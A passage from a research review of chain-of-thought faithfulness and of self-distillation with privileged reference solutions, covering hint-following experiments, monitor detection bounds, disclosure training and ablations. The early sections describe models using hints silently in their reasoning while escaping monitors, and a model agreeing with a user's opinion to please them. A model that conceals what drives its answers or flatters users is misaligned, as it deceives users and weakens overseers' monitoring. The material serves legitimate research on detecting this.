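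The figure of 0.9 is less reassuring than it looks. If every trace had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one trace in a set of sixteen would mention it about 90% of the time, but someone who read only one trace would usually find no mention.

Their second kind of evidence separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a prompt and a trace. Then:

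Direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original trace) − p(plain prompt, original trace)

Indirect effect = p(plain prompt, hinted trace) − p(plain prompt, original trace)

Suppose the model gives $42 a probability of 0.05 with the plain prompt and its original trace. Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original trace raises the probability to 0.20, a direct effect of 0.15. Keeping the plain prompt but substituting the trace written under the hint raises it from 0.05 to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.55. Most of the hint's influence therefore passes through the reasoning.

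Zaman and Srivastava used traces that never mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, they found indirect effects on every task and model. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. A bare final answer in a teacher's prompt is more like the metadata hint, so it may lead the model to decide first and explain afterward.

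These results are good evidence that a trace can drive the answer without disclosing its source, at least in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. But a reader may need to know the source to judge how far to trust the argument.

The "nudged reasoning" account also treats silent traces as real reasoning. On this view, models write steps because the steps help them reach an answer, and repeating a hint seldom helps. The hint instead influences many small choices along the way, which fits the gradual effect in the *Thought Branches* experiments. Models also often mention a hint when reconsidering an answer, which may help explain why they acknowledge wrong hints more often.

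Nudging limits how much harm a silent influence can do. The model would struggle to pursue a complicated hidden plan this way, because it has to recognize which sentence favors the hinted answer without writing its reasons down. But nudged traces are hard to spot. In informal tests, stronger models often accepted the flawed arguments, even though they could easily answer the questions themselves.

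It is harder for a model to use a hint without mentioning it when the hint requires computation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports tests of this on eleven models. They readily followed simple hints, but when a hint required a calculation, they wrote the calculation out. *Unspoken Hints* describes a similar pattern in GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, which often mentioned hints given as equations but tended to adopt bare answers without mentioning them.

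Measured faithfulness also depends on how the responses are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In the August 2026 replication, a recent judge model rated DeepSeek R1's traces as far more faithful than Anthropic had reported in 2025, while an older judge model came close to Anthropic's figure on the same traces.

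Nor does a hinted answer prove that the hint caused it. Fu and colleagues work out how much this matters. Let p₀ and p₁ be the rates at which a model gives the hinted answer without and with the hint, and let D be the share of hinted answers that a monitor flags. At least a fraction R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the hinted answers must be due to the hint. The share of *those* answers that the monitor catches lies between two bounds:

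max( 0, (D + R − 1)/R ) and min( 1, D/R )

If a hint raises the rate of the hinted answer from 20% to 50%, R, the share of those answers that the hint caused, is 0.6. A monitor that flags 45% of the hinted answers could be catching between 8% and 75% of the ones the hint caused. A widely used score equals the upper bound, so it can make models look much more open about using hints than they are.

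### Training models to disclose hints

Turpin and colleagues call their approach *verbalization fine-tuning*. They had Claude 4 Sonnet edit reasoning that the model wrote without the hint, so that it acknowledged the hint and ended at the hinted answer. They fine-tuned the Llama model on these traces, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong hinted answers.

Models with and without the fine-tuning learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but 94% of the time the fine-tuned model acknowledged hints of kinds it had not seen in fine-tuning. Only 6% of its responses exploited a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for a model that had only the reinforcement learning. For a model first trained to ignore hints, the figure was 99%, because it learned to use them again when rewarded during reinforcement learning.

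Claude wrote the acknowledgements already knowing the hinted answer, so they are also a form of rationalization. They correctly identify the hint as the reason for the answer, but they may not describe how the model used it. Zaman and Srivastava also question how far the training generalizes, because the test hints resemble the training hints.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) give a second model, the simulator, a hinted question along with the first model's trace and answer. The simulator predicts what the first model would answer without the hint, and the trace earns a reward if it leads to a correct prediction. The first model may still follow hints, but it earns no extra reward by hiding them or by claiming to have used a hint that made no difference.

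In one test question, a woman ate a donut her husband was saving, and the user suggests that she did nothing wrong. Before training, the model agreed and called the act minor. After training, it gave reasons the act might be wrong, wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion, and then agreed.

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of hint-influenced answers that a monitor detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The training helped much less with hints *against* an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's combined score for detecting influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for ordinary hints, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against an option. So the training doesn't seem to teach models to report influences in general.

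Jia and colleagues try to make the model's answer depend on its trace without rewarding any particular wording. Their *CoT Gradient* method samples and rewards attempts as usual, but only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the weight updates. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints.

The model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate without hints as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it followed wrong hints about as often. When it followed a wrong hint, about 90% of its traces reflected the hint at least implicitly, whereas under ordinary training such traces reflected the hint less and less as training went on. Reflecting a hint implicitly is a looser standard than acknowledging it, but the model had never trained on hints, so the result can't come from memorized phrases about them.

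Fu and colleagues come closest to testing privileged self-distillation. They use OPSD with a teacher that has private guidance on how to describe a hint's role, including when the model rejects the hint. The training target mixes the teacher's predictions with and without this guidance, and the loss covers only the trace tokens.

They also tried fine-tuning on traces written by a teacher given the guidance, and reinforcement learning that rewarded disclosure. Across three methods, three models and three monitors, the upper-bound score rose in all 27 comparisons and the lower-bound score rose in 26. The one decline, of 0.21 points, came from self-distillation. With one monitor, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 45.8 to 57.2 on the upper-bound score after self-distillation and to 76.3 after reinforcement learning. Gains for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model were much smaller,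 at 0.01 to 5.83 points.

Learning from a better-informed teacher therefore doesn't have to make a model less likely to disclose hints. Fu and colleagues warn that higher scores don't establish greater faithfulness, and they didn't test models instructed to conceal hints. Their teacher was given private advice about disclosure but no reference answers, so a teacher with a worked solution could have a different effect.

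## How much does the reference solution itself contribute?

A model's improvement after OPSD could come from any of several differences between the teacher and the student. Only the teacher sees the reference solution, which shows how to solve the problem but also gives the teacher worked mathematics to imitate, as a solution to any other problem would. In Zhao and colleagues' recipe, the teacher also has thinking mode on while the student has it off. To find the cause, researchers repeat the training with one or more of these differences removed.

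| Control | What it removes | What could still cause a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher has the problem only | The solution and the extra text | A difference in thinking mode |
| Teacher has another problem's solution | The solution to this problem | Worked mathematics in the prompt, or thinking mode |
| Teacher has a wrong final answer | The right answer | A longer prompt, or thinking mode |
| Teacher and student use the same thinking mode | The difference in thinking mode | The solution, or worked mathematics in the prompt |

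Applying the first and last controls together should leave nothing to learn. The teacher and student would then be the same model with the same prompt, so the KL divergence between them would start at zero.

A teacher's own success rate can't replace these controls. *PAST* (2026) proves this with an artificial task in which a model writes a string of 0s and 1s and succeeds only if all the digits are the same. A student that picks ten digits at random succeeds once in 512 attempts. Suppose the teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and predicts that digit at every position. If it wrote its own string this way, it would always succeed. But the student's last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever comes before it, so the teacher's predictions average 50/50 at every position. The student already matches that average, so learning from this teacher doesn't change it.

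### From a better teacher to a better student

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) checked whether the teacher can use the solution, whether doing so makes its token predictions more useful, whether the student learns from those predictions, and whether the student then applies what it learned when working on its own. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

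For the first step, they took the hardest level of a standard mathematics dataset and kept the problems that each model had failed 12 times. The teacher then tried each problem four more times with different prompts.

| Model | Problems | Problem only | Another problem's solution | The right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 111 | 2.93% | 1.13% | 40.54% |
| 4B | 44 | 1.14% | 1.70% | 64.20% |
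| 8B | 35 | 0.00% | 1.43% | 58.57% |

The teacher clearly uses the solution, but often by copying it. Judges found that only 45.7% of the confirmed improvements were self-contained derivations, while 33.3% closely reproduced the solution. In a similar audit of problems from OpenThoughts, 87.5% were self-contained and 10.0% were close copies.

The solution also helped the teacher recover from the student's mistakes. When Qiu and Agarwal cut off student attempts just after an error, the teacher completed 74.5% to 88.5% of them correctly with the solution and 48.5% to 66.0% without it. Giving the teacher a different problem's solution made recovery worse than giving it none.

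The teacher can recover without detecting the error, because it can start again from the solution. In a test of error detection, each model received 200 pairs of openings, one valid and one containing an error. With the solution, the models flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the erroneous openings. The 4B and 8B models flagged fewer with the solution than without it. Some of these failures were answers that the program couldn't parse. More importantly, OPSD never prompts the teacher for a verdict, and the teacher's token probabilities might still change in response to errors that it doesn't flag.

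The second part of the audit found little sign that the probabilities respond to errors. If they did, teacher and student should diverge more on wrong attempts than on right ones, but ranking attempts by divergence separated the two little better than chance in most settings. In another test, the student wrote four short continuations from a point just before an error. Choosing the one the teacher favored most, relative to the student, raised the success rate by 5.7 points at 1.7B but made no reliable difference at 4B or 8B.

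Choosing between the student's and the target's preferred token, with hindsight about which worked out better, could have gained the 4B model an estimated 11.3 points at the positions tested. But a model trained to make that choice did no better than chance.

Training can therefore reduce the loss without improving the answers. In *Privileged, but Biased*, Harne, Karkar and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on difficult tasks stayed flat or declined as the loss fell. According to Qiu and Agarwal's summary, the paper explains this by saying that the targets are pulled toward the supplied solution and the losses don't separate correct attempts from incorrect ones. On the coat problem, suppose the solution multiplies 40 by 1.25 and the student correctly starts with "25% of 40". The teacher may favor starting with the multiplication by 1.25. If the student switches, its loss falls, but it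 is no more likely to get the right answer.

For the third step, Qiu and Agarwal trained students with thinking off under teachers with thinking on. Each run covered 3,200 problems in 100 updates, and they repeated each condition three times. On five recent contests, with thinking off, students whose teachers had only the problem scored higher than students whose teachers had the solution, by 1.36 points at 1.7B, 15.21 at 4B and 8.60 at 8B. The 1.7B difference is uncertain because its interval includes zero. The 1.7B student taught with the solution barely changed, scoring 8.7% before training and 8.5% after.

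The solution seemed to help at first. After 20 updates, students taught with it were ahead by 1.02 to 1.91 points, but they had lost that lead by update 100. When thinking was enabled during the test, the differences were small and mixed.

Finally, Qiu and Agarwal ran a small pilot to test whether students use corrections they have learned. They had the teacher, with the solution in view, write corrections to marked errors, then trained 4B and 8B students on those corrections. The students became better at predicting corrections for new problems, but when they had to continue from an error themselves, they recovered no better than ordinary OPSD students. The pilot had only 20 to 25 held-out problems per model, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

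### Learning to think with thinking switched off

Qiu and Agarwal attribute the largest gains to what they call *reasoning arbitrage*. A model reasons better in thinking mode, and distillation makes some of that behavior available when the mode is off. The teacher doesn't need to see the reference solution for this to work.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly compared the effects of thinking mode and the reference solution in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* The table gives average accuracy on three contests for 8B student models tested with thinking off. The untrained model scored 19.3%.

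| Teacher's prompt | Teacher thinking on | Teacher thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Turning on the teacher's thinking made a large difference, but giving it the right solution worked no better than giving it a wrong one. Across 18 combinations of model, teacher mode and test mode, the right solution gave the best average only three times, each time by less than a point.

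The trained students' responses also looked like thinking-mode output. In some settings, up to 69.9% of them contained a marker that closes a thinking block, even though the student's thinking mode was off. Responses were 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before training.

The untrained 8B model scored 63.1% on the same contests with thinking on, compared with 44.6% for the best OPSD student with thinking off. A user who can turn on thinking and accept the longer response will usually get better results that way.

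OPSD's gains are smaller when the test uses thinking mode, and they too depend little on the solution. Li, Xue and colleagues found that students averaged 56.2% when the teacher had a full solution and 55.4% when it had none, up from 53.5% before training.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of OPSD's update with the direction that would increase reward on new problems. On Qwen3 models, the updates from all 24 versions of OPSD pointed slightly away from that direction. For the 8B model, the similarity (on a scale from −1 to 1) was −0.160 with the correct solution and −0.157 without a solution, which is consistent with the other evidence that the solution changes little. However, this similarity is a poor predictor of final accuracy, because it was also negative for the versions that greatly improved scores with thinking off.

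### Solutions to the wrong problem

Other experiments keep a solution in the teacher's prompt, but one unrelated to the problem. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it not to treat this as a hint. The results below are for the 4B model, with thinking off for both teacher and student.

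| Added to the teacher's prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 23.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 |
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The right final answer | 18.7 | 17.9 | 9.2 |
| The right solution | 30.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| Solutions to other problems | 31.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| One algebra solution, used every time | 35.8 | 31.9 | 17.7 |
| The same solution with an error and a wrong answer | 36.0 | 34.9 | 18.0 |
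| A solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Physics solutions | 18.7 | 20.2 | 8.7 |

A single unrelated solution containing a mistake gave the best scores. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that substantial worked mathematics changes how the teacher predicts tokens, and that this change produces much of the gain. Each row comes from one training run, so the order of the top rows means little. But the results would be hard to explain if the student needed the right solution.

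Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found something similar with an 8B student, with thinking turned off for both student and teacher. The student's average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher was given the solution to the same problem, and to 67.6% when it was given the solution to a different one.

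These results don't fit easily with the other studies. Qiu and Agarwal; Adhinarta and colleagues; and Li, Xue and colleagues saw little or no lasting gain when thinking was off for the teacher, the student and the test. It is also odd that accuracy collapsed to about 1% when nothing was added to the prompt, since the teacher and student should then have agreed.

The cap on each token's contribution to the loss might explain both. This explanation is inferred from the OPSD formula and does not appear in any of these papers. Qiu and Agarwal set the cap at 0.05, as do Li, Xue and colleagues. Shrestha and Tessier set it at 0.0000001 for teachers with thinking off, the same value as in Zhao and colleagues' released script for the 8B model. A cap that low removes from the gradient almost every token to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. Ichihara and colleagues follow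 the original setup, so they may have used a similar value.

In the earlier coat example, the student gives "20%" a probability of 0.6 and "Wait" 0.1, while the informed teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.02. We also assume that the teacher gives every other token less probability than the student does. Without a cap, the update raises the logit for "20%" by an amount proportional to 0.3 and lowers the one for "Wait" by an amount proportional to 0.08. With a cap near zero, it instead lowers "20%" by 0.06 and raises "Wait" by 0.01, on the same scale, which moves the student away from the teacher on both tokens.

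That could help a student that deliberates too little, since a teacher with a solution tends to discourage deliberation. It could also explain the collapse. If teacher and student agree, rounding errors determine which tokens hit the cap, and each update then widens the differences. Repeating the experiments with a cap of 0.05 would test this explanation. Until then, the wrong-solution results from teachers with thinking off are weaker evidence than they seem. The results from teachers with thinking on are more reliable, since Shrestha and Tessier used a cap of 0.06 there.

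### Six references with the same answer

Studies that compare a full solution with a bare answer usually change several things at once. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, built a dataset of 5,319 problems, each with six references that end in the same answer. They trained a 1.7B Qwen3 student with thinking off under a teacher with thinking on, then tested it with thinking on. The gains on held-out problems after 100 updates were:

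| Reference | Average tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| Right answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| Complete reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

More than half of the largest gain appears without any reference. The polished solution adds 1.30 points, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 2.41. Six references were tested, and one of six is fairly likely to look good by chance. After correcting for this, the result is no longer statistically significant. A wrong answer was about as good as none, and the longest reference was among the less useful ones.

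The solution's contribution was clearer in a second model, SmolLM3-3B. After 50 updates, the complete trace added 2.0 points over training without a reference. But when the same students answered with thinking off, those trained with the trace scored 10.6 points lower than those trained without a reference. In both models, training on long thinking-mode attempts instead turned the gains into losses, even with the same references.

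In a smaller comparison with a 4B model, *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) found differences of less than a point between teachers given clean reasoning, noisy reasoning and a bare answer. All three teachers had the right answer, so the comparison can't show what the answer added. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best form of reference varied with the student's size and the task, and that the initial KL divergence didn't predict which form was best.

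### Where the right solution helped

Shrestha and Tessier also report some of the best evidence that the solution helps. With a thinking teacher, adding the correct solution improved the 4B student on all three contests and the 1.7B student on two. On science data, it didn't help the 4B student, and the 1.7B student did better on all three science tests without it. The 8B student didn't benefit consistently on either dataset. Each condition was run only once, so the dependence on size could be partly chance.

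The solution can also help when both teacher and student have thinking on. Without it, the teacher can't produce any update, so any change must come from the solution. Qiu and Agarwal found that repeated training with the solution raised accuracy on the training problems by 2.8 to 7.4 points. On new contests, models trained with standard OPSD scored 1.92 to 3.57 points below the untrained models, but those trained with Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the signal that comes from the solution alone, scored 0.74 to 1.86 points above them. The solution therefore contains information useful to the student, which the standard method largely fails to use.

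For agents, Zou and colleagues found that a well-chosen hint could improve on GRPO and speed up early learning, but the same hint could later become redundant and encourage overfitting on small datasets. Hübotter and colleagues reported that SDPO beat GRPO at competitive programming, but their test used the same problems as training, with additional test cases. When Adhinarta and colleagues used separate problems for training and testing, GRPO raised an 8B model's score by 3.7 points, while SDPO lowered it by 2.5.

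The strongest argument for using reference solutions is that they could help with problems a model never solves alone, where GRPO has no successful attempt to reinforce. Qiu and Agarwal trained students on problems that the models had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking off, and judges confirmed these failures. After about 16 passes through the problems, the students still solved them in only 3.2% to 7.2% of attempts with thinking off, whether or not the teacher had the solution. But the same students succeeded in 61.7% to 78.2% of attempts with thinking on, so most of these problems weren't beyond the model. The training also took only about 6 to 30 updates because the problem sets were so small.

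OPSD may be a poor test of this argument. If a student never starts a workable approach, the teacher can only score unworkable attempts. POPE and DAIL use the solution to start the model on an approach it would not have found, and both improved results on problems the model had repeatedly failed. The OPSD controls don't show that the solution is dispensable in such cases.

### If the solution costs more than it adds

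A reference solution is hard to justify if it raises the student's score by a point or not at all, and also shortens useful deliberation or teaches the student to cite a source it doesn't have. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students who saw only the question wrote about "the given solution". A developer whose teacher has thinking on and whose student has it off can leave the solution out. The teacher then has no solution to cite, and the developer no longer has to check thousands of solutions for errors. Substituting another problem's solution would be less effective at preventing such citations, because the teacher could still refer to "the example".

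Reinforcement learning would still need reference answers for marking. The solution is also necessary when the teacher and student have the same thinking mode, because without it there would be nothing to distill.

It is uncertain how far this advice extends, because most of the evidence comes from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which make it unusually easy to turn thinking on and off. The tasks are mostly contest mathematics, and most runs last 100 updates with attempts of about 1,024 tokens. A much larger model might learn more from a solution, or might need one even less. A developer can find out by training a second student with the same settings but no solution, then testing both students with thinking on and off. The early lead that Qiu and Agarwal saw at update 20 is a reason to compare the students at several points in training.

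## Which training methods use the solution without teaching dependence on it?

A developer can prevent dependence on the solution by leaving it out, but then the model gets no help on problems it never solves alone. Other methods keep the solution and try to limit what the student learns from it by changing what the teacher sees, how the model writes the trace, how much of each update comes from the teacher, or what the teacher is rewarded for.

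### A plan in place of the solution

*Is More Privileged Information Better?* replaces the full solution in OPSD's teacher prompt with a plan and keeps the student's prompt and the loss the same. Before training, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model reads each problem with its solution and fills in four fields. For the coat problem, they might look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Initial state | A price p, a rise of 25%, then a cut of 20% |
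| Goal | The price after both changes |
| Constraints | Each percentage applies to the current price |
| Path | Apply the rise to p to get a new price, then apply the cut to the new price |

Each step of the path also lists the conditions for taking it and the state it leads to. The plan omits the final answer.

Students taught with plans cited missing sources much less often. By the end of training, 3.0% of ordinary OPSD students' responses to training problems mentioned a solution, answer key, hint or guidance that wasn't in the prompt, compared with 0.5% for students taught with plans. On new problems, the rates were 2.2% and 0.4%. These rates measure what trained students wrote without a hint, so they are more direct evidence than counts in training data. But the label in the teacher's prompt presumably changed along with the contents, and either change could have reduced the citations.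 Giving the teacher the full solution under the plan's label would separate the two effects.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. Students taught with plans scored 1.8 to 2.6 points higher than OPSD students, averaged over three contests, at the three model sizes tested. But these scores use the best checkpoint for each contest separately. When another comparison used one checkpoint per method for all three contests, students taught with plans scored 0.7 points lower at 1.7 billion parameters, the same at 4 billion and 0.7 points higher at 8 billion.

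The plan's contents seem to matter. The 4-billion-parameter student averaged 64.3% after training with the correct plan, 62.2% with the steps in a scrambled order, and 61.8% with a plan for a different problem, the same as before training. This differs from the earlier experiments in which another problem's solution worked as well as the right one.

### Shorter and more abstract hints

Tian and colleagues removed the steps altogether by having a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model turn each reference solution into three short hints. For the coat problem, the *strategy* might be "multiply the successive percentage factors", the *framing* "follow one quantity through changes whose base shifts", and the *category* "arithmetic with percentages". These hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the full solutions.

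The table shows average accuracy on three contests, again with the best checkpoint for each. The second column comes from a check of hints for 1,200 problems.

| Teacher's hint | Hints that give away the answer | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | All | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 1.42% | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 0.33% | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 0.08% | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
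| Final answer only | All | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

Tian and colleagues repeated the training three times each with the full solution, the framing and the category. When scores are averaged over all checkpoints rather than taken from the best one, the category hint beat the full solution by 1.0 points at 4B and 0.6 points at 8B, and it was ahead in every run at both sizes. At 1.7B, it was 0.3 points behind.

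Surprisingly, a category hint such as "arithmetic with percentages" taught more than a worked solution, probably because the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off. Earlier experiments found that a teacher in this setup needs no solution. The main comparison doesn't include a student trained without a hint, so it can't show whether the category helped.

Abstract hints also didn't reliably restore deliberation. Students taught with the best abstract hint backtracked more than those taught from full solutions at 1.7B, but less at 4B and 8B.

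The riskiest type of hint depends partly on the harm. Robert and Qader rank the bare answer as riskiest, but the full solution looks worse for citations and lost deliberation. It led to more citations than a plan, did more harm than a bare answer in Kaur and colleagues' tests with long reasoning, and moved the teacher's predictions furthest from the student's at all three sizes Tian and colleagues measured. The bare answer probably comes next, because a teacher that has it can still steer toward a result without a reason. Plans and strategies are probably safer, followed by framings and categories. The order below the full solution is based mainly on what each hint reveals, since nobody has compared citation rates for all of them.

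A hint can also be a critique of the student's own attempt. Wu and colleagues compared critiques with reference solutions stripped of their final answers, giving each kind of hint to a model that was continuing its failed attempts at 197 hard problems. The model produced 166 correct traces covering 60 problems with critiques, and 56 correct traces covering 27 problems with the edited solutions. A critique refers to the mistake the model has just made, whereas a solution may follow a different route from the attempt.

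### Averaging over several views

A reference solution is only one correct way to solve a problem. Saadi and Wang (2026) show in *One Teacher, Many Views* that the teacher's predictions can depend heavily on which correct solution it has. In one example, they changed the solution slightly while keeping the problem and the student's text fixed, and only one of the teacher's five most likely next tokens remained in the top five.

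Saadi and Wang's method, Monte Carlo Privileged Distillation, still uses one solution per problem. It hides a random 30% of the solution's tokens (40% for one model), does this four times with different tokens, and averages the teacher's four sets of predictions. The student trains to match the average. Saadi and Wang tested this on 500 problems with two correct solutions each. When they swapped one solution for the other, the averaged predictions changed less than ordinary OPSD's on 80.4% of the problems.

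Accuracy was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than with OPSD on four models. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training with a single masked version reached 40.3%, barely above OPSD's 40.1%, while using four versions reached 41.2%. The extra teacher passes added 10 minutes to a run of about an hour and a half.

Averaging the predictions can reduce the influence of one solution's wording or order of steps, but it probably won't stop citations. If the teacher's prompt introduces all four versions as a reference solution, all four sets of predictions will give the word "reference" a higher probability, and so will their average. Saadi and Wang don't report citation counts.

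*AVSD* (2026) combines three hints: the full solution, its opening steps and the final answer. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.2. The teacher gives it 0.6 with the full solution but only 0.1 with either of the other hints. The teacher's average is 0.27, so training on the average would make the token more likely, even though the teacher's probability is lower than the student's with two of the three hints.

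AVSD instead starts from the average of log(T/S) over the three hints, which is −0.10 here, and adds back part of the difference between the two kinds of average. The added part is large only if the hints shift the token's probability in the same direction, and it is never larger in size than the starting value, so it can't reverse the update. In this example the final signal is −0.09, so the token becomes slightly less likely. A phrase that all three hints make more likely would still be reinforced.

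*AVSD* reports that its method beat OPSD by 2.2 to 3.2 points on contest mathematics. When Saadi and Wang ran the method, it scored 0.3 to 1.4 points below OPSD on all four models. One possible reason is that *AVSD* used a weaker OPSD baseline, which would make the improvement look larger. It trained the baseline with reverse KL, while Zhao and colleagues got their best results with forward KL.

### Writing a skeleton first

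When the model writes the whole trace with the answer in view, the hint can't simply be made vaguer, because the trace has to lead to a particular response. Peng and colleagues add an intermediate stage. The model first writes a *skeleton*, a list of abstract steps with tags such as PLAN, INFR (inference), EVAL (evaluation) and BTRK (backtrack). It then writes the full trace by following the skeleton. For the coat problem, the skeleton might be:

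1. PLAN: decide which price each percentage applies to.
2. INFR: calculate the price after the rise.
3. INFR: apply the cut to that price.
4. EVAL: check the result against the original price.

A step may include "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The answer stays in the prompt throughout, but the skeleton gives the model something else to follow, whereas a suppression prompt only forbids mentions of the answer.

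All three kinds of anchoring were lower with the skeleton than with the neutral prompt. On the 0 to 100 scales that Peng and colleagues used for the suppression prompts, lexical anchoring fell from 41.9 to 30.3, trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 33.3, and probabilistic anchoring from 52.3 to 40.8. Suppression, by contrast, had raised the trajectory score. The traces are still anchored to some extent, since the model can choose the steps of the skeleton by looking at the answer.

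Models sometimes leave out the tags or put details of the answer into the skeleton. To make this less likely, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write in this format and trained students on its traces. On difficult user requests, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 59.5 with these traces, 51.5 with suppression and 50.8 with the neutral prompt. The largest gains over suppression, about 10 points, were on the 2025 AIME, where a 32-billion-parameter student scored 59.2%, compared with 49.2% with the stronger suppression prompt.

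But the same model had scored 73.3% on the AIME before this training. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 70.0% to 44.2% even with the best skeleton traces. The method reduced the drop in contest mathematics scores but did not prevent it.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether seeing the answer helps at all. On 16,000 queries, they compared traces written with the answer in view with the best of three attempts that a strong model wrote without it. On the same test of user requests, students trained on the unaided attempts scored 46.7, compared with 44.0 for ordinary answer-visible traces, 48.2 for prompted skeletons and 55.1 for the fine-tuned version. The prompted version's small lead is the fairer estimate of what the skeleton itself adds, because the fine-tuned version also benefits from a specially trained teacher.

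### Keeping the teacher to tokens the student might choose

Wu and colleagues intervene at every token. (Confusingly, their method and the skeleton method both have the abbreviation SSR.) One copy of the model sees only the problem, and another also sees a hint. With S and T for their predictions, the model draws its next token v from

P(v) = T(v) / Σ T(u) if S(v) > 0.02, and P(v) = 0 otherwise

where the sum covers every token u with S(u) > 0.02. They call this *student-support projection*. Suppose a trace for the coat problem has reached "so the price rises to $50." and only four tokens are possible:

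| Next token | Without the hint, S | With the hint, T | After projection, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Then | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| hint | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0 |

The hinted copy's most likely token, "hint", is below the threshold, so the model can't write it. The other three tokens keep their relative probabilities under T. The hint can still affect which plausible step comes next, but it can't introduce a word that the student would hardly ever use.

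The rule blocks good ideas that the student rarely has, as well as citations. For example, projection blocks the key step of a proof if it starts with a token that the student gives a probability of 0.01. This matters a great deal on the 197 problems, since the model had failed each one 64 times. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with projection by continuing the same failed attempts from the same points, with the same critiques as hints.

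| | Ordinary sampling | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct continuations | 68.62% | 5.71% |
| Problems solved at least once | 92.89% | 31.98% |
| Phrase matches per trace | 25.44 | 0.02 |
| Lexical anchoring, all traces | 76.46% | 41.97% |
| Lexical anchoring, problems both solved | 85.04% | 84.47% |
| Probabilistic anchoring, all traces | 10.94% | 4.25% |
| Probabilistic anchoring, problems both solved | 8.41% | 5.58% |

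The prompt included the instruction "do not discuss the hint itself", but ordinary sampling still produced 25.44 matches, which is further evidence that such instructions can fail. Projection nearly eliminated the matching phrases.

The anchoring results are less impressive. Lexical anchoring barely changed on problems that both versions solved. A correct trace has to contain the answer, so most of the overall drop in lexical anchoring reflects the larger number of wrong traces. Probabilistic anchoring fell on those same problems, but by less than half as much as it did overall.

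The threshold controls this trade-off. In a separate test with one attempt per problem, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.02 to 0.001 increased the number of correct traces from 6 to 31 to 119, and the phrase matches per trace from 0.04 to 0.16 to 2.0.

To recover more problems at 0.02, Wu and colleagues repeat the process:

1. The model summarizes a failed attempt, compares it with the reference solution and writes a critique. The critique may not contain the final answer or new numerical results.
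2. The program finds the ten positions in the attempt where the critique changes the model's predictions most, and cuts the attempt at one of them.
3. The model continues from there under projection.
4. If the new attempt also fails, it goes through the same steps, for up to four rounds.

This method started from 16 failed attempts per problem and solved 60 of the 197 problems (30.5%) after one round and 147 (74.6%) after four. Correcting 64 failed attempts once each, which takes the same number of continuations as the four rounds, solved 102. The choice of where to cut also helped, since one round with random cuts solved 38 problems rather than 60.

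Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the correct traces and resumed reinforcement learning. Their 8-billion-parameter model reached 66.8% on three contests, versus 61.9% for reinforcement learning alone and 64.1% for OPSD. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 57.4%, versus 52.2% for reinforcement learning alone. All of these scores, including the baselines, come from the checkpoints that did best on the test contests. The training traces had clean phrase counts, but as with their other methods, nobody checked what the trained students wrote.

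### Letting the reward set the direction

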